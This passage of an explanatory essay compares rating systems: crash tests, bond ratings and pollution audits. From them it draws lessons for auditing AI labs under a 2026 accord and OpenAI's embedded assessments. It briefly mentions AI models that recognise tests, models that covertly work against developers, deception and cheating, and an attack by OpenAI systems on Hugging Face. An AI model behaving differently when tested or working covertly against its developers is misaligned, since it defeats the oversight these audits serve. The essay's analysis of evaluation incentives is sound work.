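Careful drivers may be more likely to buy well-rated cars, and they would die less often whatever they drove. Liu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing cars just above and below the cut-offs between grades. In the original side test, a car gets a good structural grade if the pillar behind the front door ends up at least 12.5 centimetres from the middle of the driver's seat. A car where that distance is 12.4 centimetres protects its driver almost equally well but gets a worse grade. If death rates differ sharply between two such cars, the likely reason is that different people drive them. From such comparisons, they estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of award-winning models about 22 percent less likely to die.

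That is more than the entire 12 percent benefit that Teoh and Monfort found, but they counted deaths per crash, while Liu and colleagues counted deaths per vehicle on the road, a figure that also reflects the crashes careful drivers avoid. Some of the 22 percent may also come from the cars, because the award depended on features such as roof strength that the model's crash measurements did not include. Even so, adjusting for age and sex does not account for how fast someone was driving, so part of the 12 percent could reflect more careful drivers.

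Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, controlled for differences between drivers by comparing different versions of the same model, assuming that a model attracts similar drivers from year to year. Among passenger cars, those with one to four government stars had significantly higher death rates than those with five. IIHS's frontal ratings also predicted deaths in cars, though from a smaller sample. Neither set of ratings predicted deaths in trucks. The worst-rated trucks had lower driver death rates on average than the best-rated ones, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007).

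The method does not entirely remove the objection because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model may attract more cautious buyers once it wins an award. But their analysis linked worse crash measurements to more deaths after allowing for who bought the cars. The ratings probably reflect real protection in passenger cars, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### The side that nobody tested

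Cars might have become stronger even without the small overlap test, through better steel or tougher laws. The best evidence that the test itself made a difference comes from the passenger side of the car, which the test did not originally cover.

IIHS had always crash-tested the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. In 2016, it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated good again. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. Sales of the Forester had risen after its good result three years earlier.

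Parts of the RAV4's structure came up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door opened, so a passenger could have been thrown out. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely. Engineers could see that these two vehicles had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but were also much weaker on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side alone.

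Carmakers reinforced only the side that IIHS tested. General improvements in car design would have strengthened both sides, so the difference is hard to explain except as a response to the test.

It is debatable whether this counts as gaming. The driver's protection was real, and IIHS said it had encouraged carmakers to fix that side first if doing so would get improvements into more vehicles quickly. But they left the passenger's side weaker for up to four years, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. A buyer who saw a good rating would reasonably have assumed it applied to both front seats.

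IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in the older moderate overlap test. Both did well, which did not surprise its engineers. Raters in countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the right side of the car, so companies that sold the same design worldwide had to strengthen both sides. But only IIHS ran the small overlap test. It is harder for a company to build for one test when several raters test the same danger in different ways.

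IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. In that first year, vehicles averaged 2.3 on the passenger's side and 3.4 on the driver's, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). IIHS then made passenger-side protection a condition of its top award, as *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* reports, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested rated good on both sides. Since 2024, IIHS has combined the two tests into a single rating, according to its *About our tests*.

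Carmakers also design to the cut-offs within a test. Liu and colleagues plotted the measurements behind the original side test and found that results for the central pillar and the dummy's ribs bunched just inside the limits for a better grade. The bunching around the limit for a good grade became more pronounced between 2005 and 2015. It resembles the spike at 90 among Los Angeles restaurants, where a lenient inspector could give a restaurant a last point it hadn't earned. But a carmaker has to build a stronger pillar to get past the limit, so this kind of gaming still produces some safety.

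### Doctored cars and software that recognised a test

Daihatsu, a Japanese subsidiary of Toyota, cheated in tests that it ran itself. In April 2023 it admitted that it had modified door linings for side-impact tests, so the tested cars differed from the ones it sold. That December, an outside committee reported 174 more irregularities, the earliest from 1989. In some tests, a timer set off the airbags instead of the sensor that customers would depend on. The committee put much of the blame on extremely tight development schedules.

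These tests were for government approval rather than ratings, but a rater that accepts a company's own results runs the same risk. A rater can guard against doctored test cars by buying a car from an ordinary dealer and crashing it itself. That is expensive, and IIHS lets carmakers do some of the work. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* includes forms for submitting physical tests and computer simulations for its new whiplash rating, along with a policy on verifying manufacturers' tests. Such a system depends on the rater checking enough of the results to deter cheating.

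Testing cars bought from dealers would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the software responsible was in the cars it sold. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software kept the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

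Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable equipment and measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. The software could detect the laboratory procedure, but it ran as usual during the researchers' drives. AI raters face a similar problem when a model can distinguish a test from normal use.

Volkswagen's customers were also unlikely to notice the fraud. A driver whose airbag fails has good reason to complain, but nitrogen oxides mostly harm people outside the car. An organization that rates products on the harm they do to outsiders can expect less help from customers in catching cheating, so it has to do more of the checking itself.

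### What to do when every car rates good

IIHS created the small overlap test because its moderate overlap test no longer distinguished most vehicles from one another. Most vehicles rated poor or marginal when the moderate overlap test began in 1995, but by 2012 nearly all rated good. IIHS examined the serious frontal crashes that still occurred in good-rated vehicles, found that about a quarter were small overlap crashes, and designed the new test around them. It has since retired or replaced several other tests.

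| Original test | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 1995–2024 | A version from 2022 that adds a dummy of a small woman in the back seat |
| Head restraints and seats | 1995–2022 | A whiplash test, with a protocol from December 2025 |
| Side | 2003–2022 | A version from 2021 with 82 percent more crash energy |
| Roof strength | 2009–2022 | No new test; a similar federal standard took full effect by 2017 |
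| Braking to avoid other vehicles | 2013–2022 | A version from 2024 with higher speeds, motorcycles and trucks |

Roof strength shows how a voluntary rating can prepare the way for a law. Carmakers had an incentive to meet IIHS's standard for a good rating, and between 2013 and 2017 the government phased in a similar standard for all carmakers. After that, buyers could learn very little from a good roof-strength rating, and IIHS could spend its money on other tests.

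NHTSA was slower to respond to saturation. GAO warned in 2005 that most vehicles had four or five stars, which left carmakers with little incentive to improve and buyers with little to compare. NHTSA was also about to raise the speed of the compulsory frontal test to match the one in its ratings. It introduced stricter ratings in 2011, but Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that most vehicles still earned four or five stars.

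When tests are replaced, the same grade can mean different things in different years. A 2015 Top Safety Pick needed no crash-prevention technology, while a 2017 winner needed an advanced system. Carmakers also complain about the expense. The UK brand director of Dacia, which sells cheap cars, told Auto Express that "adding safety technology adds cost" and that customers should decide whether to pay for it. That argument is reasonable for features that protect only the buyer, provided the buyer understands the risk, but it is much weaker for features that protect other people.

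New requirements can also make a rating harder to interpret. Parkers describes a car that Euro NCAP capped at one star because its third row of seats had no seat-belt warning. A strict cap gives the manufacturer a strong incentive to add the warning, but a buyer who sees one star might think the car collapsed in a crash test.

### Four grades or a continuous score

IIHS takes dozens of precise measurements, then gives most buyers a four-level grade and an award that a car either wins or does not. Liu and colleagues estimated how much useful information this loses. From crash measurements, vehicle dimensions and records of driver deaths, they calculated how likely a typical driver was to die in each model. Award winners averaged 7.9 driver deaths per million vehicles every three months, and other models averaged 10.0. But the safest winner was at about 5.5 and a quarter of the winners were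 above 8.5, a difference that buyers could not see from the award alone.

They then used sales data to estimate how much buyers valued the award, and simulated what people would have bought if they had seen a continuous safety score instead. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4 percent, or about 1,850 of the roughly 25,000 vehicle occupants who die on American roads each year. When carmakers could adjust their prices, deaths fell by 5.2 percent, because the less safe cars became cheaper and kept some of their buyers.

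Much of the improvement came from measuring risk better rather than from showing finer differences. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues kept a simple award and gave it to the same share of vehicles. Choosing the winners by estimated risk of death cut deaths by 3.8 percent. The existing award can exclude a car that does very well on most tests but badly on one, while rewarding a more dangerous car that barely meets every cut-off.

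A reasonable argument for coarse grades is that a company whose car falls just short of a cut-off has a strong incentive to improve it, perhaps stronger than if a small improvement raised its score only slightly. But coarse grades give companies already above the cut-off no reason to do more, and the rater has to guess where to set it. Liu and colleagues could not predict how carmakers would redesign their cars under a continuous score. Instead, they calculated that award-winning models would have to lose nearly a quarter of their safety advantage over other models to cancel out the benefit of a continuous score, a loss they considered implausibly large.

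Their simulation assumes that people would understand a decimal score as easily as an award, which is doubtful. A continuous score can also make random variation look meaningful. IIHS thought that the small differences between the two sides of the Tucson and the CR-V might be just normal variation between tests, and a score with two decimal places would have turned them into a ranking. Liu and colleagues recommend at least offering a continuous score alongside the grades. A rater that did so could also publish its margin of error.

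### Why the ratings ignore weight

A car that hits a fixed barrier experiences roughly what it would in a collision with another car of the same weight. Frontal ratings therefore leave out a major factor in crashes between two vehicles, which is that people in the heavier one are usually safer. *Minicars as Group Do Badly in IIHS Frontal Offset Crash Testing* reports that IIHS tells buyers to compare ratings only within a weight class, because small cars have "an inherent safety disadvantage". A small car with a good rating may protect its driver less well than a large SUV with a worse one.

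Including weight would make the ratings more accurate for the buyer, but Duong and Scott argue that it would make the roads less safe for everyone else. In two-vehicle crashes in Texas, an extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31 percent. Earlier studies estimated an increase of up to 47 percent. If heavier cars earned better ratings, more people would buy them, and the next buyer would need a still heavier car to be equally safe.

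Duong and Scott estimate that under such a system, every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle would lead buyers to choose a vehicle about 7 pounds heavier. They put the cost of the additional deaths at about $213 million a year. The estimate of buyers' response is not statistically significant, and Duong and Scott acknowledge that the cost is imprecise. The danger that heavy vehicles pose to other people is much better established, and it is enough to explain why a rater might not want to reward weight.

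An AI safety score could have the same flaw if it gave a lab credit for security agents that protected a customer by disrupting other people's computers. Raters can avoid this by checking whether each item in the score protects people in general or only moves the danger from the buyer to someone else.

Leaving weight out of a car's rating removes a reward for endangering people outside the car, but giving carmakers a reason to protect those people takes a separate test. Australia, Europe and Japan were already rating how badly cars injured pedestrians when GAO wrote its review in 2005. The US government was not, and it published its first pedestrian-protection results more than 20 years later, for 2027 models. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 carmakers met the criteria.

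## Bond ratings and paid auditors

The insurers that fund IIHS's crash tests lose money when people crash. Bond rating agencies have a weaker reason to be accurate, because they earn most of their fees from the borrowers they grade. AI labs are now choosing their own outside safety auditors, so the history of bond ratings is a useful guide to what could go wrong.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, or issuer, promises to pay interest and return the money on a set date. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to keep that promise. S&P's scale starts with AAA, AA, A and BBB, which make up "investment grade". It then runs from BB down to D, which is for bonds already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades further, and each step is called a notch. Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, use similar scales.

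### How rules created customers for ratings

John Moody published the first letter grades for company bonds in 1909, covering most railroad bonds listed in the United States. No regulation referred to the grades, and public information explained most of them. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that investors demanded a higher return on a bond when Moody graded it lower than its market price implied.

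Regulators later gave investors another reason to care about ratings. In 1936, they barred American banks from holding bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, began using ratings from a short list of approved agencies to help set how much capital stockbrokers needed, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else bears them.

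Bank capital rules could make a rating very valuable. From 2002, an American bank generally needed $4 million of capital to back $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to back $100 million of AAA securities made from similar loans. The lower requirement applied whether or not the securities deserved the rating. Bernstein and colleagues point out that rules like these would create demand even for ratings that contained no information.

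For about 60 years, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed for company bonds in 1974. Economists often suggest that the agencies switched because photocopiers made it too easy to share a manual without paying. The railroad company Penn Central also defaulted in 1970, which frightened investors and made other issuers keener to prove they were sound. Under the issuer-pays model, everyone can see the rating for free, but an agency that gives a low one may lose a customer.

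### S&P's ratings before and after 1974

For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to test whether charging issuers led to higher ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so a general change in companies' financial health should have affected both.

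While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

The comparison cannot show which agency was right before 1974, and S&P may have been too harsh. But if S&P were only correcting for that, it would have had little reason to raise its ratings mainly where the fees were largest, so payment by issuers is a better explanation.

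A long relationship with an agency seems to help a firm's rating too. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. Investors partly allowed for this, paying less for those firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

Charging investors instead would not necessarily solve the problem. Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, built its business on fees from investors. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. An investor whose capital requirement depends on ratings would like a risky, high-return bond to be graded as safe. The study is a draft and covers only one agency, but it suggests that a rater can be biased toward whoever pays it if the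 payer benefits from a good grade.

### Making a safe slice out of risky mortgages

The worst failures came in securities made from home loans. Suppose a bank pools ten mortgages of $100,000 each, every loan has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. None of these loans deserves a high rating on its own.

The bank now sells claims on the pool in slices. Investors in the senior slice receive the first $600,000 that the borrowers repay, investors in the middle slice the next $200,000, and investors in the bottom slice whatever is left. The senior slice loses money only if at least five of the ten borrowers default. If each borrower's default is independent of the others, the chance of that is only 0.16 percent. An agency might well rate the slice AAA, which would turn 60 percent of a pool of risky loans into a top-rated investment.

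But borrowers do not default independently. When house prices fall nationwide, many get into trouble at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a slump, and each borrower has a 55 percent chance of defaulting in a slump and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 10 percent chance of default (0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10), but the senior slice is about 45 times riskier than it would be if defaults were independent.

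| | Independent defaults | Defaults that share a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one loan defaults | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the senior slice loses money | 0.16% | 7.4% |

An agency could therefore estimate every loan's default risk correctly and still badly misjudge the risk of the slice. The agencies assumed some correlation between defaults, but they underestimated how many would happen together.

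Banks then gathered middle slices from many pools into a new pool, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and sliced that too. In the example, a middle slice loses money if three or more borrowers default, which has a 97 percent chance of happening in a slump. If the slump is national, nearly all the middle slices in the CDO lose money together, so even its senior slice has little protection.

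In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), the economists John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs to see whether a leading agency had followed its own model. The agency often approved a larger AAA slice than the model supported. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA slices, as would be expected if the agency wanted to give every issuer roughly the same result. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA slice had the protection of a BBB.

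The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments suffered worse downgrades than the others. If analysts had good reasons to overrule the model, those CDOs should have held up at least as well.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A Senate subcommittee examined securities from 2006 and 2007 backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records. It found that rating agencies later cut more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings on these securities to junk, meaning below investment grade.

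These figures count downgrades rather than losses. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed the payments on private mortgage securities until the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost only 2.3 percent on average. The original ratings were therefore less wrong than the downgrades suggest, at least for securities backed directly by mortgages, though government support for the economy also helped borrowers keep paying. However, AAA is supposed to mean almost no risk of loss, and many owners had to sell at far lower prices long before 2013.

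### Ratings shopping without any dishonest raters

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, a 2009 paper by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, explains how. In their model, agencies give unbiased opinions that contain random errors. The issuer looks at several and publishes only the most favourable, a practice called ratings shopping. Investors don't account for the unpublished opinions.

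Suppose a security deserves 5 out of 10, and each agency is equally likely to give it a 4, a 5 or a 6. A single agency's rating will average 5. If the issuer publishes the higher of two ratings, that rating averages 5.4, and the highest of three averages 5.7. Now suppose the security is so complicated that agencies are equally likely to give it a 3, a 5 or a 7. The highest of three then averages 6.3. Ratings inflation gets worse when issuers have more agencies to choose from and when the product is harder to judge.

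This helps to explain why mortgage securities had less reliable ratings than ordinary company bonds, which are simpler. But the model depends on investors being naive. If they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached, they could discount the rating. Requiring issuers to publish every rating they had requested would eliminate the benefit of shopping for ratings.

Issuers of mortgage securities could easily shop for ratings because an agency often gave a preliminary view and received most of its fee only if it was hired. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by the economists Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. Shopping would produce this pattern, although issuers may have had other reasons to use one agency.

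In October 2007, Moody's chief executive told the board that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality", according to a passage reproduced in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Issuers hired whichever agency would give a slice of debt its top rating with the smallest cushion of lower slices to absorb losses first.

Competition may have weakened ordinary company ratings too. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until Fitch became a serious rival in the late 1990s and 2000s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares them. Where Fitch's share was larger, ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher, tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well.

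Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about those industries might have pushed ratings up. Kee-Hong Bae and two co-authors argued this in a 2015 paper and found that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared after they controlled for lasting differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on who pays for them, at least for company bonds.

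Rules that refer to ratings make accuracy less valuable. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, models an agency that can sell both information about risk and a lower capital requirement. In the earlier example, a AAA rating reduced the capital the bank needed by $2.4 million. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the rating is worth $240,000 a year regardless of the actual risk.

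If the regulatory saving is large enough, the agency in the model stops investigating and gives out top ratings, because issuers will pay for them anyway. With a smaller saving, ratings can become more or less informative. A regulator who wants to use a safety score should therefore ask how much a company would pay for the score if nobody believed it.

### What ordinary ratings still got right

Ratings of ordinary companies have long been useful. In S&P's historical records, about one in 200 companies rated A defaulted within five years, compared with roughly one in six rated B. An agency paid by the companies it rates can evidently keep its grades in the right order over several decades. Lenders have plenty of data on corporate defaults, and a company that borrows every year gives an agency repeated chances to learn from its mistakes.

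*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the think tank PPI, argues that the issuer-pays system gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives would. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs.

That defence is sound, but it covers only the order of the grades. A pension fund that buys a AAA security wants to know that it is very unlikely to lose money, not just that it is safer than a BBB. The mortgage ratings failed as measures of absolute risk even where they ranked securities correctly. Absolute risk is harder to rate for AI labs because there is no long record of catastrophes to calibrate grades against.

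### Reforms, and the return of the problem in private credit

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to inspect rating agencies. An SEC rule also requires issuers of structured products, such as mortgage securities, to share their data with rating agencies they have not hired, so that those agencies can publish unsolicited ratings. The European Union began supervising rating agencies directly and limited how long one agency could rate certain repackaged securities. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle American claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

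None of this ended the issuer-pays model. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Senator Al Franken that would have had a board choose the first agency to rate each structured product. The final law replaced the amendment with a study, which the SEC published in 2012. The SEC never set up the board.

Similar worries have returned in private credit, where investment funds lend to companies in place of banks. Insurers buy many of these loans, and the amount of capital they must hold still depends partly on ratings. Some of these ratings are private letter ratings, which the public cannot see. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of America's state insurance regulators, counted more than 8,000 privately rated securities held by insurers at the end of 2023, up from fewer than 3,000 in 2019.

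When the NAIC's staff assessed 109 privately rated securities, the agencies' ratings averaged nearly three notches higher than their own. The sample was a small share of all such securities and may not be typical, and the staff may have been too strict. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies could face commercial pressure to inflate their ratings. Insurers still rely on ratings that issuers pay for, but since January 2026 the NAIC's staff, who have no fee at stake, have been able to challenge and overrule a rating that they consider at least three notches too high.

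### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Franken's idea of taking the choice of rater away from the issuer was never tried in the bond market, but something close to it was tried in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

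The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
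- Independent engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in their chimney gases. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles cluster at 90.

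Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were more honest when the factory neither chose nor paid them. The false reports therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few bad auditors.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. This is stronger evidence than the restaurant, car or bond studies, because random assignment means differences between the groups probably came from the reform. The evidence also covers every step from accurate scores to less harm, and much of the benefit went to people who lived near the factories and bought nothing from them.

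The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could shut a factory down, and honest reports to someone without that power might have had less effect.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later government statements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over the most advanced models:

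1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

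Trump called the voluntary Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalized industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible laws later. Gan's model gives little reason to expect the Accord to slow the race, but good audits could still find faults before they hurt anyone.

The companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with the government's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,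 notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These deadlines are in a slightly odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor might check. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards. Until they agree, a lab can choose its auditor and much of what the auditor checks.

Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells audits of this kind, complains that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to do one, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two labs could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is correct. Nothing in the four layers stops a lab from ratings shopping by asking several auditors for proposals and hiring the one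 that proposes to examine the least.

The four layers also do not require a lab to publish anything. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, so customers, recruits and insurers may never see it. An unpublished report could still prompt the company to fix a problem, but it could not help a safer lab win business.

### Access instead of fees

OpenAI has gone further than the Accord's brief terms. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in which four outside organisations would work with the company's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its Accord commitments.

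| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

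At least two of these groups have tried to avoid the issuer-pays model. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading labs. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

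Transluce refused a fee, but it is not fully independent of OpenAI because it still needs the company's permission to see anything. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot. The two also plan a fuller assessment in 2027, so Transluce has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, as a bond agency does with a regular client.

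OpenAI also has some control over what the public learns. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These models may matter most for catastrophic risk, since a lab's most capable models are often unreleased. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version of the report.

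The agreements also contain some protections. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will explain how this affected its conclusions. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers can't see the withheld evidence, but they can learn that it exists. Bond investors got no such disclosure when an issuer withheld a bad preliminary rating.

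The programme still falls short of the "employee-like access" for outside evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

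OpenAI let these groups in voluntarily, and an assessor with limited access can still learn something important. NPR also mentions a recent METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development, which alarmed people in the field. Outside evaluators can evidently publish worrying findings about one lab and still be invited into another. That is encouraging, but a few voluntary pilots cannot show what will happen when a finding would delay a valuable product.

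### Who should choose the auditors?

The White House has preferred to let the industry police itself, and several groups want to check it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the labs. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, said he joined after it ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to testing their models.

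Commercial auditors have fewer of these personal ties, but may know less about AI and would depend more on fees. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships, and independent reviews of their work. These measures would stop a lab from passing off a weak audit as a strong one. But they would not change who hires the auditor, and the large bond agencies gave unreliable ratings despite being well qualified.

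In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a lab time to fix a problem before the assessor discloses it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give software companies a similar delay, because early publication can help attackers. But when the finding concerns a careless decision rather than a flaw someone could exploit, a delay mainly protects the lab.

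In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a more ambitious approach, a standards body that would test models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed the idea. American stockbrokers pay for FINRA through their fees, and the SEC supervises it. The law requires most brokers to join, and a broker who dislikes an examiner cannot take the fee elsewhere. An AI body with the same powers would remove the main incentive behind ratings shopping, but not if labs could leave whenever they liked.

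Such a body could run the Gujarat system. Labs would pay into a common fund, the body would assign each lab an auditor, and a second team would repeat part of the work. Random assignment would be harder than it was for several hundred factories, because there are only a handful of leading labs and few groups able to audit them. Someone would also have to exclude auditors with ties to a lab, which might leave very few to choose from.

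An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution audit. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model and read the same records if the lab were required to keep both and give the team access.

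## Report cards that grade AI companies

An outside auditor can see only what a lab agrees to show. Several groups avoid relying on that access by grading labs mainly on public information, such as published policies, technical reports and news stories. The labs don't pay for these report cards, so the raters don't risk losing a fee when they give a low grade. But they know only what companies disclose or journalists uncover.

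The best-known report card is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute has published four editions since 2024. The latest, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

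The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, then graded the companies against absolute standards, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

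| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
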